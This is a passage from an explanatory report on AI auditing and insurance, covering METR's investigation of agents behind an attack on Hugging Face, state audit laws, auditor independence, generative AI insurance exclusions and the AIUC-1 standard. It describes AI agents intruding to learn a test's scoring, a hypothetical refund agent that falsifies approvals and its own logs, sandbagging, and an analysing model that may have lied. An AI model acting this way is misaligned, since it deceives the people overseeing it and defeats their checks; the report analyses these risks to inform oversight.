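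This material let the investigators study the agents' motives, which an outsider with only Hugging Face's records could hardly have done. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. They could also check whether their records were representative. At first they had about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted this limitation in a draft, OpenAI supplied a much larger set. The investigators then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

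The investigators could not test how the main model involved would behave in other circumstances, because they could not run it. It was an internal model that OpenAI had withdrawn even from its own researchers. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned repairs would help. METR also could not rule out that agents had altered some of the records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation, including of the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

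The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that some of the agents in the attack had also run on. METR found that the model made errors and often accepted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had lied. Auditors who rely on AI to read evidence may therefore have to audit their own tools too. The investigation used about $400,000 of computing credit, which is within the estimated price range of an entire AAL-1 audit.

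### Which laws require an outside assessor?

OpenAI invited METR although no American law required it to. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an independent audit (Cooley, 2026). A developer that used no outside evaluators can presumably say so in the risk report it must publish.

The EU's Code of Practice goes further on testing by requiring signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. Signatories can skip this step if a model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or if they search early and find nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The duty covers tests of models and does not amount to an audit of the company.

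Illinois will be the first American state to require such an audit, under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year to assess their internal controls and report whether they have substantially complied with the act. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and, according to Cooley, must have none of the conflicts of interest that the act specifies. The developer then has 30 days to send the report to two state agencies and publish a redacted copy.

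However, the developer still writes the framework. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the audits will confirm whether companies comply with their own standards, so a developer with low standards could pass. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but Brundage and colleagues found no accepted criteria for frontier AI that were detailed enough to use. An auditor might therefore satisfy the act with either three weeks of reading documents or six months of testing. If Edelman's theory holds here, whatever the first auditors do in 2028 will come to count as best practice.

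The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill introduced in May that has not become law, would have the state decide how much access developers must give auditors. From 2029, developers could hire only state-accredited auditors. They would have to show auditors the unredacted versions of their published documents and could not make payment depend on the result. Auditors would also have to report whether a developer's public statements about catastrophic risk were inconsistent with the audit's findings, a question close to the one in California's suit against OpenAI.

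The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would go further and place government evaluators inside AI companies, as Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). On-site evaluators could follow decisions as managers made them, much as an AAL-3 auditor would, and would not depend on the developer for fees. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give them a reason to listen to the evaluators. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

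Government evaluators would need enough staff to keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises another federal proposal that would require an agency to test models before release but let developers release them anyway if it missed the deadline. Even so, the institute suggests that a government service could be faster and more independent than a new private profession while there are only about five frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They doubt that most governments could hire and keep enough experts, and they do not want a single institution to have so much power over AI.

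### Why developers hesitate and auditors may go easy on them

Developers worry that outsiders will leak their secrets. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) identify seven security risks, including theft of the model, accidental exposure of data, stolen passwords, and access that continues after the work has ended. They want to make access easier, although Google funded the project and a developer could use such a list as an excuse to share less. They match each type of access to its risks, propose precautions such as time limits, and specify whether the developer, the evaluator or both should take them.

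METR's experience shows that worry about auditors' security is reasonable. METR (2026) discloses that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used it for three weeks to run public models, consuming credits worth about $600,000. Around May, METR accidentally exposed a database that contained some data from private models, though it believes no attacker saw the data. It keeps its most sensitive information behind stricter barriers and has since hired a head of security.

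Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers. Auditors could work in an AI developer's offices, on computers the developer monitors, and only some of them might see the most sensitive files. But a developer that watches the auditors closely may learn what the tests are and train its next model to pass them. Encrypted computing environments could hide the model from the auditors and the tests from the developer. Researchers have tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that customers do not use.

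Cooley warns that an audit report could guide regulators and serve as evidence in a lawsuit, and recommends that companies review the role of legal privilege. Since the Illinois attorney general will receive every report, a developer's lawyer may try to narrow what the auditor examines or writes down.

Auditors who depend on a developer's goodwill will find the developer's restrictions hard to resist. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, though METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. METR also admits that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected its judgement in drafting and editing, although it stands by its conclusions. One commenter on the LessWrong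 version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called for access and editorial independence like those of the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. With a statutory right of access, METR could have insisted on seeing what OpenAI left out of scope. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors can.

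METR takes no payment from developers for assessments like this one, but it accepts free computing credits. Most auditors will need fees, and the Gujarat pollution experiment is a reason not to let clients choose and pay them. Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to payment by the client. Financial auditors often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. A firm that audited only the five or so frontier developers, and charged them equally, would get about 20% of its fees from each. To get below 15%, it would need at least seven such clients or a good deal of other work.

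Qualified people are also scarce, and many own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues propose barring a developer's shareholders from leading its audit but letting them do other work on it if they disclose their holdings. They also propose training and accrediting academic researchers as auditors.

The hardest problem is still measurement. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reports that TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that private auditors would make highly subjective judgements without clear national standards. OpenAI and Anthropic nonetheless supported the law. This objection is weaker when an auditor checks facts, such as whether a developer ran a promised test or delayed a release after a bad result, than when she has to decide how much deception is tolerable or how much a test can reveal.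 If a model behaves honestly in 300 independent trials, she can be 95% confident that it deceives in fewer than 1% of such cases. But if a developer's agents perform a million similar tasks a day, they could still deceive in nearly 10,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the test.

### Specialists or accounting firms?

Specialist evaluators such as METR have the skills to test a model for sandbagging or to find weaknesses in the software that monitors it. Accounting firms have more experience tracing records to their source, managing large teams and documenting a judgement so that another auditor can check it. An accountant might notice that a manager approved a safety test two days after the model's release, but would be less likely to notice that the model had failed the test on purpose.

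Neither accounting firms nor evaluators like METR are clearly more independent. An accounting firm has formal rules on conflicts of interest and thousands of other clients, so it could afford to lose one developer. But it may also hope to sell that developer consulting services, which is why Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between auditing and other work. METR avoids fees, but it could do little of its current work if developers stopped giving it access.

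Liability affects large accounting firms and specialist auditors differently. A large firm can pay substantial damages, so it has reason to check carefully but also to promise little. The firms that audited online platforms, for example, excluded algorithms from their opinions. Specialists have much less money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, far less than the billion dollars of damage that is the threshold for a catastrophic risk under the state laws. Brundage and colleagues fear that small auditors will refuse to examine the riskiest systems, because a developer could sue over an honest report that hurt its share price. They propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, provided that injured people still have someone to sue.

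They also expect specialists and large firms to work together, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole audit. If an accounting firm leads, it may leave out findings about deception that its specialists consider likely but cannot prove to the standard of a financial audit. If a specialist leads, the opinion will probably reveal more about the models, but anyone who relies on it and suffers a loss may recover less. The two could instead sign separate opinions, the accounting firm's on the company's records and the specialist's on how its models behave, each with its own level of assurance.

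## What does AI insurance exclude, cover and require?

An insurer whose policy covers an AI agent has promised in advance to pay for the agent's mistakes, while an auditor pays only if someone sues her and wins. The insurer therefore has a more direct interest in how the agent behaves. When the furniture retailer renews its insurance, the questions about AI on the form may matter less than an *endorsement*, a sheet at the back of the policy. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard endorsements that remove coverage for losses arising from generative AI.

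### Why insurers are ending silent cover

A general liability policy pays when a business injures someone or damages their property, ordinarily whether an employee or a computer program made the mistake. A policy that doesn't mention AI may therefore cover AI losses, which the industry calls *silent* cover. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* says a self-driving car's crash can fall under general or product liability insurance, a biased hiring tool under employment practices insurance, and exaggerated claims to investors about AI under directors' and officers' insurance. The law firm wrote this for policyholders, so it reads the policies generously. But another firm, Lathrop GPM, points out that insurers' rush to add exclusions suggests the older policies may well cover AI.

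Insurers never charged for this risk, and it could produce many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 shops, each with a 1 in 200 chance of a $100,000 claim in a year. It can expect about 50 claims, costing $5 million, and the total will be fairly stable because a wet floor in one shop has no effect on the others. Now suppose 3,000 of the shops use agents built on the same model, and an update makes them all give the same dangerous advice. If customers sue one in ten of those shops, the 300 extra claims cost the insurer another $30 million. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* reports that insurers worry about large, systemic losses of this kind, and about how hard AI systems are to understand and model.

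The number of AI-related lawsuits grew almost elevenfold from 2021 to 2025, according to a study by the broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Alana McMullin, a partner at Lathrop GPM, says in the article that most AI cases so far have concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and securities. Insurers therefore seem to be reacting mainly to familiar kinds of lawsuit rather than to agents that deceive their supervisors.

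Silent wording is also a problem for policyholders, who may not learn whether they are covered until they make a claim. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports a warning that such wording could lead to disputes over several types of policy.

### The three standard exclusions

The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy forms for American insurers. (This ISO is unrelated to the body behind ISO/IEC 42001.) In July 2025 it published optional generative AI exclusions, which insurers could attach to policies from January 2026.

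| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes when the loss arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

*Personal and advertising injury* covers wrongs such as defamation, invasion of privacy and copying someone's advertising ideas. A retailer with CG 40 48 would lose cover if its AI agent libelled a competitor but keep it if the agent's advice injured a customer. The choice between CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 could be worth millions of dollars.

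All three forms define generative AI as any machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses such as text, images or code (quoted in Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). The retailer's customer-service agent clearly fits this definition, but software that only scores job applicants might not.

The words "arising out of" are harder to interpret. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If the estimate contributes to a later accident, the exclusion could apply to the whole claim. Jones Day says that courts should read exclusions narrowly and in favour of cover, and advises policyholders to negotiate an exception for incidental use. In July 2026 McMullin said that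 no court had yet shown how it would interpret these exclusions.

### Broader exclusions

W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has written what it calls an "absolute" exclusion for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability policies. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone. Its definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or content. This would include the retailer's applicant-ranking software and probably its spam filter. Hamilton, another insurer, limits its exclusion to generative AI but applies it to claims "in any way involving" the technology, according to the law blog Policyholder Pulse.

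Absolute exclusions can also remove coverage for claims about how well a company managed its AI. Lathrop GPM lists among the excluded items inadequate AI governance, policies, training or controls, statements made by chatbots, and regulators' investigations of AI risk management. If shareholders sued the retailer's directors for ignoring reports of false refund approvals, an insurer whose policy had such an exclusion could refuse to defend them. Because the insurer would not pay for bad AI governance, it would also have little financial reason to check whether the governance is good.

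John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, has warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh makes money by arranging cover for clients, so it would prefer narrower wording, but Doyle's point is reasonable because so much ordinary software contains some AI.

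### How many policies contain an exclusion?

An insurer licensed by a state usually has to file a new form with the regulator before using it. Trades Coverage, a marketplace that sells insurance to contractors, searched these filings up to 31 July 2026. It found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were already in force. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) repeats the second figure under a headline about policies, but the figure counts filings. An insurer that filed one exclusion for three subsidiaries in 49 states could generate 147 records before adding it to any policy. It could also attach one filed form to 100,000 policies.

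*Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big “I”, explains why insurers file forms they may not use. Some want to keep the option open, start a state's approval period early, or reserve an exclusion for their riskiest customers. AIG, for example, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that it had filed exclusions but had no plans to use them at that time.

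The association also summarises an analysis of filings from January to late April 2026, in which seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the generative AI exclusions. Regulators had approved about 41% and rejected fewer than 1%. They usually rejected exclusions because the wording was too broad, failed to define generative AI properly or conflicted with state AI laws. About 40% of the exclusions were for *umbrella* and *excess* policies, which pay when a loss is too large for the main policy. A business may therefore lose its cover for large AI losses even if its main policy still covers small ones.

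AI exclusions are now available in almost every state and some policies contain them, but nobody has published a count of those policies. A co-author of the ISO forms told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. According to *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, Gallagher has seen exclusions start to appear in general liability policies. In September, the think tank's report found most insurers silent on AI. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions as spreading through general and professional liability policies. The article is tagged with the name of Testudo, a company that sells replacement cover. Testudo's co-founder had predicted that 95% of insurers would use the ISO exclusions immediately, which does not fit the September report.

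Filings also leave out part of the market. *Surplus lines* insurers, which take risks that ordinary licensed insurers avoid, generally do not need approval for their forms. The agents' association reports that some of these insurers have already used AI exclusions.

### What the new AI policies pay for

Insurers and start-ups now sell *affirmative cover*, which explicitly covers AI losses. The agents' association mentions Testudo, Munich Re and Armilla as providers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also writes the standard discussed below, offers another version. Much of what buyers know about these products comes from the companies selling them.

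| Seller | What triggers a payment | Who is insured | What the seller examines first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testudo | Other people's claims for financial loss, injury, property damage, defamation, copying or disclosed data | Companies that use other firms' generative AI | Exposure to AI lawsuits, without an "invasive" audit |
| Munich Re | An AI system misses an agreed level of performance | Mainly AI sellers that guarantee performance, and some users | The system's past performance and testing |
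| Armilla | A model performs worse than it did when assessed | Companies that sell or use the model | The model itself |
| AIUC-backed policy | Losses from what a certified agent does | The agent's seller and, in one case, agents its customers deploy | The agent and the company's controls, under AIUC-1 |

Munich Re, a German company that also insures other insurers, has sold performance cover since 2018. Armilla's chief executive described a similar approach to the Financial Times in 2025, in which his company assesses a model, judges how likely it is to deteriorate, and pays if it does. A chatbot whose share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85% might trigger a payment, but one that had always given 5% of customers wrong answers would not, even if one of those answers had serious consequences.

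Testudo's trigger is better suited to accidents because it depends on harm to someone, not on a drop in accuracy. But Testudo requires the least testing and promises buyers they will avoid time-consuming audits, which makes the policy easier to sell but gives Testudo less information about how an agent behaves. Testudo also doesn't currently insure companies that develop generative AI or sell it as a service, so the retailer could buy its policy but the vendor could not.

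The limit on payments matters as much as what triggers them. An insurer might add AI to a $5 million professional policy but cap AI losses at $250,000. Fenwick warns that an endorsement that seems to grant cover can narrow it by listing the only AI losses the insurer will pay for. Trades Coverage found no product from a state-licensed ("admitted") insurer that replaces the cover the ISO forms remove. Testudo operates through Lloyd's of London, whose policies in the United States are mostly surplus lines, so state guarantee funds usually won't pay claims if the insurer fails.

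### One injury under different policies

Suppose a customer asks the retailer's agent whether she has to fix a tall bookcase to the wall. The printed instructions say she must, but the agent tells her it is unnecessary if she puts the heavy books at the bottom. The bookcase falls on her, and the retailer settles her claim for $2.4 million. The retailer has a general policy with a $1 million limit and an umbrella policy that adds $5 million. The table leaves out lawyers' fees and, except in the Testudo-type policy, the part of a loss the policyholder pays first.

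| Insurance | Insurers pay | Retailer pays |
|---|---|---|
| General and umbrella policies, silent on AI | $2.4 million | Nothing |
| The same, with CG 40 48 on the general policy | $2.4 million | Nothing |
| Silent general policy, AI exclusion on the umbrella | $1 million | $1.4 million |
| CG 40 47 on the general policy, similar wording on the umbrella | Nothing | $2.4 million |
| Ordinary professional liability policy only | Probably nothing | $2.4 million |
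| Testudo-type policy only, with a $2 million limit after the first $50,000 | $2 million | $400,000 |
| Performance policy only, agent no less accurate than before | Nothing | $2.4 million |

A professional liability policy usually covers customers' financial losses from bad work or bad advice. It often excludes bodily injury because the general liability policy is supposed to cover that. Once the general policy excludes injuries caused by AI, those injuries may not be covered under either policy. The vendor's professional policy could have the same exclusion, and even if it doesn't, the vendor's contract probably caps what the retailer can recover.

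The retailer could still dispute a refusal under CG 40 47 by arguing that the injury arose from an unsecured bookcase and that the agent's advice was incidental. It would have a better chance if the customer also complained that the box contained no wall bracket, because in most American states an insurer must defend the whole lawsuit if any part of it might be covered. Fenwick observes that cover often depends on how a claimant describes the claim. The customer's lawyer wants a defendant with insurance, so he has a reason to emphasise the missing bracket and say little about the agent. If lawyers often do this, court records will understate how many injuries involve AI.

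The false refund approvals differ because the agent deceived its owner and the retailer lost its own money, a loss that the usual policies barely cover. General liability insurance never covered it, with or without an AI exclusion, and Testudo's listed triggers all concern harm to other people. Crime insurance typically covers theft by employees or outsiders, and the agent is neither. Cyber insurance is designed mainly for attacks and data breaches, and nobody attacked the agent. The retailer would probably have to recover the money from the vendor, whose professional policy might pay if it has no AI exclusion.

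### What the AIUC-1 standard requires

AIUC combines insurance with a standard, AIUC-1, and a certificate. Its co-founder, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) as he was launching the company that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk", since insurers can make certain precautions a condition of cover. The July 2026 version of AIUC-1 contains 51 current requirements. AIUC sent it to the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, with its *Response to Consultation*.

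| Category | Requirements | Example | Separate outside tests of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from another | None |
| Security | 10 | Stop the agent exceeding its authority | Deliberate attacks |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or out-of-scope answers | Harmful answers; out-of-scope answers; risks the company defines |
| Reliability | 4 | Block unauthorised use of tools | False information; misuse of tools |
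| Accountability | 15 | Name someone to approve important changes | None |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction | None |

Testers repeat the six outside tests at least every three months. They examine an agent much more closely than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate requires, and the schedule suits software that changes every few weeks. For most of the other requirements, the company shows an auditor its policies, settings, logs or records. On weapons of mass destruction, the main evidence is the model developer's own test results, which the retailer's vendor would get from the developer without having to repeat the tests.

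Accredited auditing firms check the controls, and AIUC runs the recurring tests. After reviewing both, AIUC issues a certificate for a specific agent to the company selling it. BSI and Sensiba, which both sell the audit, describe it differently. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* says that its audit covers governance, policies, processes and operational controls, while Sensiba says that an auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. The consultancy CompliancePoint estimates in *What is AIUC-1* that a company with AI governance already in place may need only five to ten weeks to obtain the certificate.

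AIUC's submission uses an unauthorised refund as its example. The vendor would show that the agent can use only approved payment tools, that its transactions have a limit, and that the system records each use of a tool. A tester would then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions. These checks would catch many of the faults in the retailer's agent, and the vendor could not pass just by producing a policy on refunds.

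But the standard makes some useful precautions optional, including human approval of sensitive actions, flagging of risky outputs for human review, a way for users to stop the agent, and tamper-evident logs. The vendor could therefore earn the certificate even if its agent can alter its own log. The tests for harmful answers cover deception, but mainly in what the agent tells users. A tester who tries to trick the agent into paying a refund may never see whether it falsifies its log when doing so would improve its score.

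AIUC sensibly advises the Board that banks should rely on records of what an agent did, such as payments, permissions and approvals, and treat the agent's written reasoning as an unverified explanation. An agent that falsifies its approvals could also write a false account of its reasons. The reasoning can still be useful in an investigation, as it was when METR examined the attack on Hugging Face, but a retailer checking refunds should start with the bank statement.

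ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says it received the first AIUC-1-backed policy. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports the company's statement that "leading insurers" offered the policy after the tests, and that it covers agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. A customer would still need to know whether the policy names it as an insured party or only protects ElevenLabs when customers sue. A separate ElevenLabs guide lists 5,835 tests across 14 categories of risk, an average of about 417 per category. If the agents passed every test in a category of that size, and the tests were independent and realistic, a buyer could be 95% confident that the agents fail less than about 0.7% of the time in that category.

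AIUC has several interests in the result. It writes the standard, runs the tests, decides who gets a certificate and offers insurance to certificate holders. According to Schellman, one of the auditing firms, AIUC's team also helps the client fix gaps before the tests begin, which ISO/IEC 42006 would not allow a certifier of AI management systems to do. These conflicts of interest are easier to justify for an insurer than for other certifiers, because an insurer loses money if it passes a dangerous agent. That justification is weaker if the "leading insurers" bear most of the losses and AIUC earns its income from fees and commissions. AIUC discloses its commercial interest to the Board and warns that relying on a few assurance providers could create "correlated false confidence".

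### What an insurer asks at renewal

Most retailers will fill in a form to renew an ordinary policy rather than go through AIUC-1. Lathrop GPM tells clients to check applications and renewals for questions about AI, and to expect closer scrutiny from 2026. The questions below are invented but cover subjects a general insurer might reasonably raise.

| Question | What the insurer can do with the answer | Could the retailer answer well while its agent falsifies approvals? |
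|---|---|---|
| Do you use generative AI, and what for? | Decide whether to add an exclusion | Yes |
| Do you have a written AI policy? | Screen out the least organised applicants | Yes |
| Does a person approve important actions? | Estimate how often mistakes get through | Yes, if it relies on the agent's log |
| Will your vendor pay for claims against you? | Look for someone to share the loss | Yes |
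| How many refunds last quarter had no matching approval in a supervisor's own records? | Compare the agent with those of other customers | No |

The first four answers are easy to collect from thousands of customers, and an underwriter may handle dozens of renewals in a week. Only the last question requires the retailer to compare the agent's log with another record. To set a price from that answer, an insurer would also need the total number of refunds and some idea of what figure is normal. Insurers can't estimate a normal figure until many customers start counting.

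*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, urges insurers to follow the example of cyber insurance, where applicants with good safeguards may pay less. It recommends that AI insurers ask for documented risk assessments, bias tests, adversarial testing and incident plans. Some of these would produce evidence about how a system behaves, but an insurer that accepts a description of the testing instead of the results would not see that evidence.

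A policyholder can lose its coverage over a wrong answer on the form. In 2022 Travelers asked a federal court to cancel a cyber policy because the policyholder, an electronics manufacturer, had overstated its use of a second login check, and the manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. The retailer's lawyer will therefore want to know what "a person approves" means before anyone ticks the box, and she may have to ask the vendor's engineers. Insurers would get more reliable answers if they defined the term on the form.

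An analysis of the 2026 filings predicts that insurers will use two types of AI exclusion. One would exclude all AI losses, and the other would restore cover for AI use that the customer has disclosed and an outsider can audit. The second type would give a retailer a financial reason to demand reliable logs from its AI vendor, which no AI safety statute requires it to do.

### What frontier developers can buy

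Companies that develop AI models can buy ordinary business insurance, including directors' and officers', cyber and technology professional liability policies, but they have difficulty finding enough cover for losses from their models. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with help from the broker Aon, though another of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in damage at which California and New York classify a risk as catastrophic.

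An Aon executive told the newspaper that insurers lacked the capacity to cover model developers fully. A fault in a leading model could harm the customers of thousands of businesses in the same week, whereas a furniture retailer's bad advice injures the retailer's own customers. Insurers who exclude AI from those businesses' policies limit their exposure to such a fault, but they would take on much of that exposure again if they sold the developer a large policy.

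A company can instead *self-insure*, or pay losses from its own money. The simplest way is to accept a large *self-insured retention*, the amount it must pay before an insurer contributes. According to the same report, OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money for claims and had discussed creating a *captive*, an insurance company that its parent owns and funds. Anthropic was using some of its own funds for a $1.5 billion settlement with authors over copyright. An uninsured developer would also have to use its own funds to pay for losses caused by a model escaping control, though neither case involved that.

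Fenwick explains that a captive can fill gaps by paying the retention, covering what other policies exclude, or providing a layer between two commercial policies. Suppose a developer has a $500 million loss, a $50 million retention and $300 million of outside insurance above it. If its captive covers the retention and the remaining $150 million, the group still bears $200 million of the loss. The captive makes money easier to find when a loss occurs, but it transfers no risk to outsiders unless it buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. A reinsurer would then have its own reason to examine the developer's safeguards.

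Some losses are uninsurable by law. California's Insurance Code bars insurers from paying fines, penalties or restitution in unfair-competition cases brought by the attorney general. Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies partly on the state's unfair-competition law, and if the state wins penalties on that claim, OpenAI will have to pay them itself.

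## Do insurers reduce harm or only liability?

A company has less reason to avoid a fine or any other loss if its insurer will pay for it. This effect is called *moral hazard*. For example, if the furniture retailer is fully insured for injuries that follow from its agent's advice, it has less reason to check the advice. But the insurer can also require precautions that the retailer would otherwise have skipped.

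Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses the term *net regulatory effect* for the harm insurers prevent by making policyholders safer, minus the harm added by moral hazard. Suppose the AI agents of 1,000 uninsured retailers cause 100 injuries a year. The retailers then buy insurance and take less care, which would raise the number to 120. If the insurer's requirements prevent 35 of those injuries, 85 remain and insurance has made customers safer. If the requirements prevent only five, 115 remain, so more customers are injured than before, although those who are injured are more likely to receive compensation.

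Cristian Trout is a research fellow at the AI insurer AIUC, so his employer would gain if governments relied more on insurers. He says he finished the research before he joined and that AIUC did not pay for it. His main opponents are Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers will make AI much safer.

### Why an insurer might try to prevent losses

Once an insurer has sold a policy, it saves money on every claim that never arises. To reduce claims, it can charge careless customers more, refuse to cover the worst of them, or require precautions as a condition of cover. It can also inspect or monitor customers during the year and make them pay part of each loss. Insurers sometimes also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws, as American car insurers did for airbags.

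Competition weakens some of these incentives. If an insurer spends $50,000 teaching the retailer to test its agent, a rival can offer the now safer retailer a lower premium the following year. Trout therefore expects an insurer with a large market share to invest more in prevention. He also reports, from conversations in the industry, that insurers pay disproportionate attention to policies with limits above roughly $100 million. An insurer might send an engineer to visit a frontier developer but is more likely to send the retailer a form to fill in.

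A liability insurer saves as much money when an injured customer's lawsuit fails as when nobody gets hurt. If good lawyers cost less than good safeguards, the insurer may prefer to pay for lawyers, including those who keep the findings of a hacking investigation from the staff who need them.

### A premium that ignores precautions

Suppose the retailer has annual sales of $80 million, and its agent's bad safety advice leads to an average of $30,000 in claims a year. For $15,000 a year, the retailer could buy software that compares the agent's advice with the printed instructions before a customer sees it. The software would cut average claims to $10,000 a year. It saves more than it costs, so a sensible regulator would want the retailer to have it.

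The table compares the retailer's average yearly costs with no insurance and under two policies that each pay every claim in full. One insurer charges 0.05% of sales. The other charges the amount it expects to pay in claims, plus $10,000 for its expenses and profit.

| Insurance | Cost without the check | Cost with the check | What the retailer gains by buying the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 |
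| Premium based on sales | $40,000 | $55,000 | Loses $15,000 |
| Premium based on expected claims | $40,000 | $35,000 | $5,000 |

When the premium is based on sales, the retailer pays for the check, but the insurer keeps the entire $20,000 reduction in claims. Making the retailer bear a quarter of each claim would help, but the check would then save the retailer only $5,000, which is still less than the check costs. The insurer could solve the problem without any calculation by refusing to cover retailers that lack the check, as long as competitors did not offer cover without it.

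A premium based on sales still makes growth more expensive. If the retailer's sales rose to $160 million, its premium would double to $80,000. Trout uses this to answer critics who say that insurers cannot tell a careful AI company from a careless one. Even a crude premium makes a company pay more as it does more business, so it might expand less recklessly.

That works only if the insurer measures the activity that causes the risk. If the retailer's premium is based on sales, it would not change even if the retailer's agent gave ten times as much safety advice without selling more furniture. Revenue is a better measure for a developer that sells access to its models, but it misses models that the developer uses only internally. Those models could damage the developer's own safety research or attack another company before they earned any revenue.

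### Cyber insurers as regulators

Insurance against hacking is the closest precedent for AI insurance, and the American government has long hoped it would improve security. In *Insuring Cyberinsecurity* (Talesh, 2025), Talesh, who has extended Edelman's theory to insurers, studied whether it did. Between 2016 and 2022 he interviewed 70 people in the business, including underwriters, brokers, lawyers and risk managers, and attended eight industry conferences. He also analysed 60 application forms and 26 policies, and ran 300 simulations in a commercial database that brokers use to advise clients on how much cover to buy.

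Insurers advertised many services for preventing attacks, such as staff training, security scans and help with writing a response plan, but most customers ignored them. People Talesh interviewed estimated the uptake at below 10%. Some customers feared that the insurer would use what it learned to reject a later claim. Others were too busy or thought an attack unlikely. Large companies often had their own security tools, so low uptake does not always mean poor security. The services were also inexpensive because, as one security expert explained, an insurer cannot put $120,000 worth of protection into a policy that costs $20,000.

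Insurers were competing hard for new business, so they did not make customers use the services. A broker told Talesh that whenever another insurer entered the market, "you scratch off another question" from the application form. One company's head of security discovered that a colleague had wrongly answered yes when asked if the company had a written security plan, an incident response plan and yearly risk assessments. The company changed the answers to no at renewal. The insurer lowered the company's premium and never asked about the change.

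None of the 26 policies rewarded customers for complying with privacy law. Insurers generally agreed to cover fines unless the law forbade it or the customer had committed a crime, and only one policy excluded deliberate violations. Customers did use the lawyers and investigators that insurers offered, but this help came only after an attack had succeeded.

Talesh calls insurers "symbolic regulators". Privacy laws often require "reasonable" security without defining it, so insurers and the security firms they work with define it through the tools and procedures they sell. Legislators and regulators then treat insurance as a legitimate way to improve security, without evidence that it does. This process resembles legal endogeneity, with an underwriter's checklist serving the role of an employer's grievance procedure.

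The market changed towards the end of his research. After a surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, insurers raised prices in 2021 and 2022 and said they were demanding better security. Talesh writes that it is still unclear whether they did. Trout is more optimistic in his reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). He says that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on certain requirements, such as *multi-factor authentication* (a second proof of identity besides a password). But several of Talesh's interviewees considered scans from outside a company's network unreliable, and a requirement achieves little if nobody checks that customers' answers on the form are true.

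### Did insured companies suffer fewer losses?

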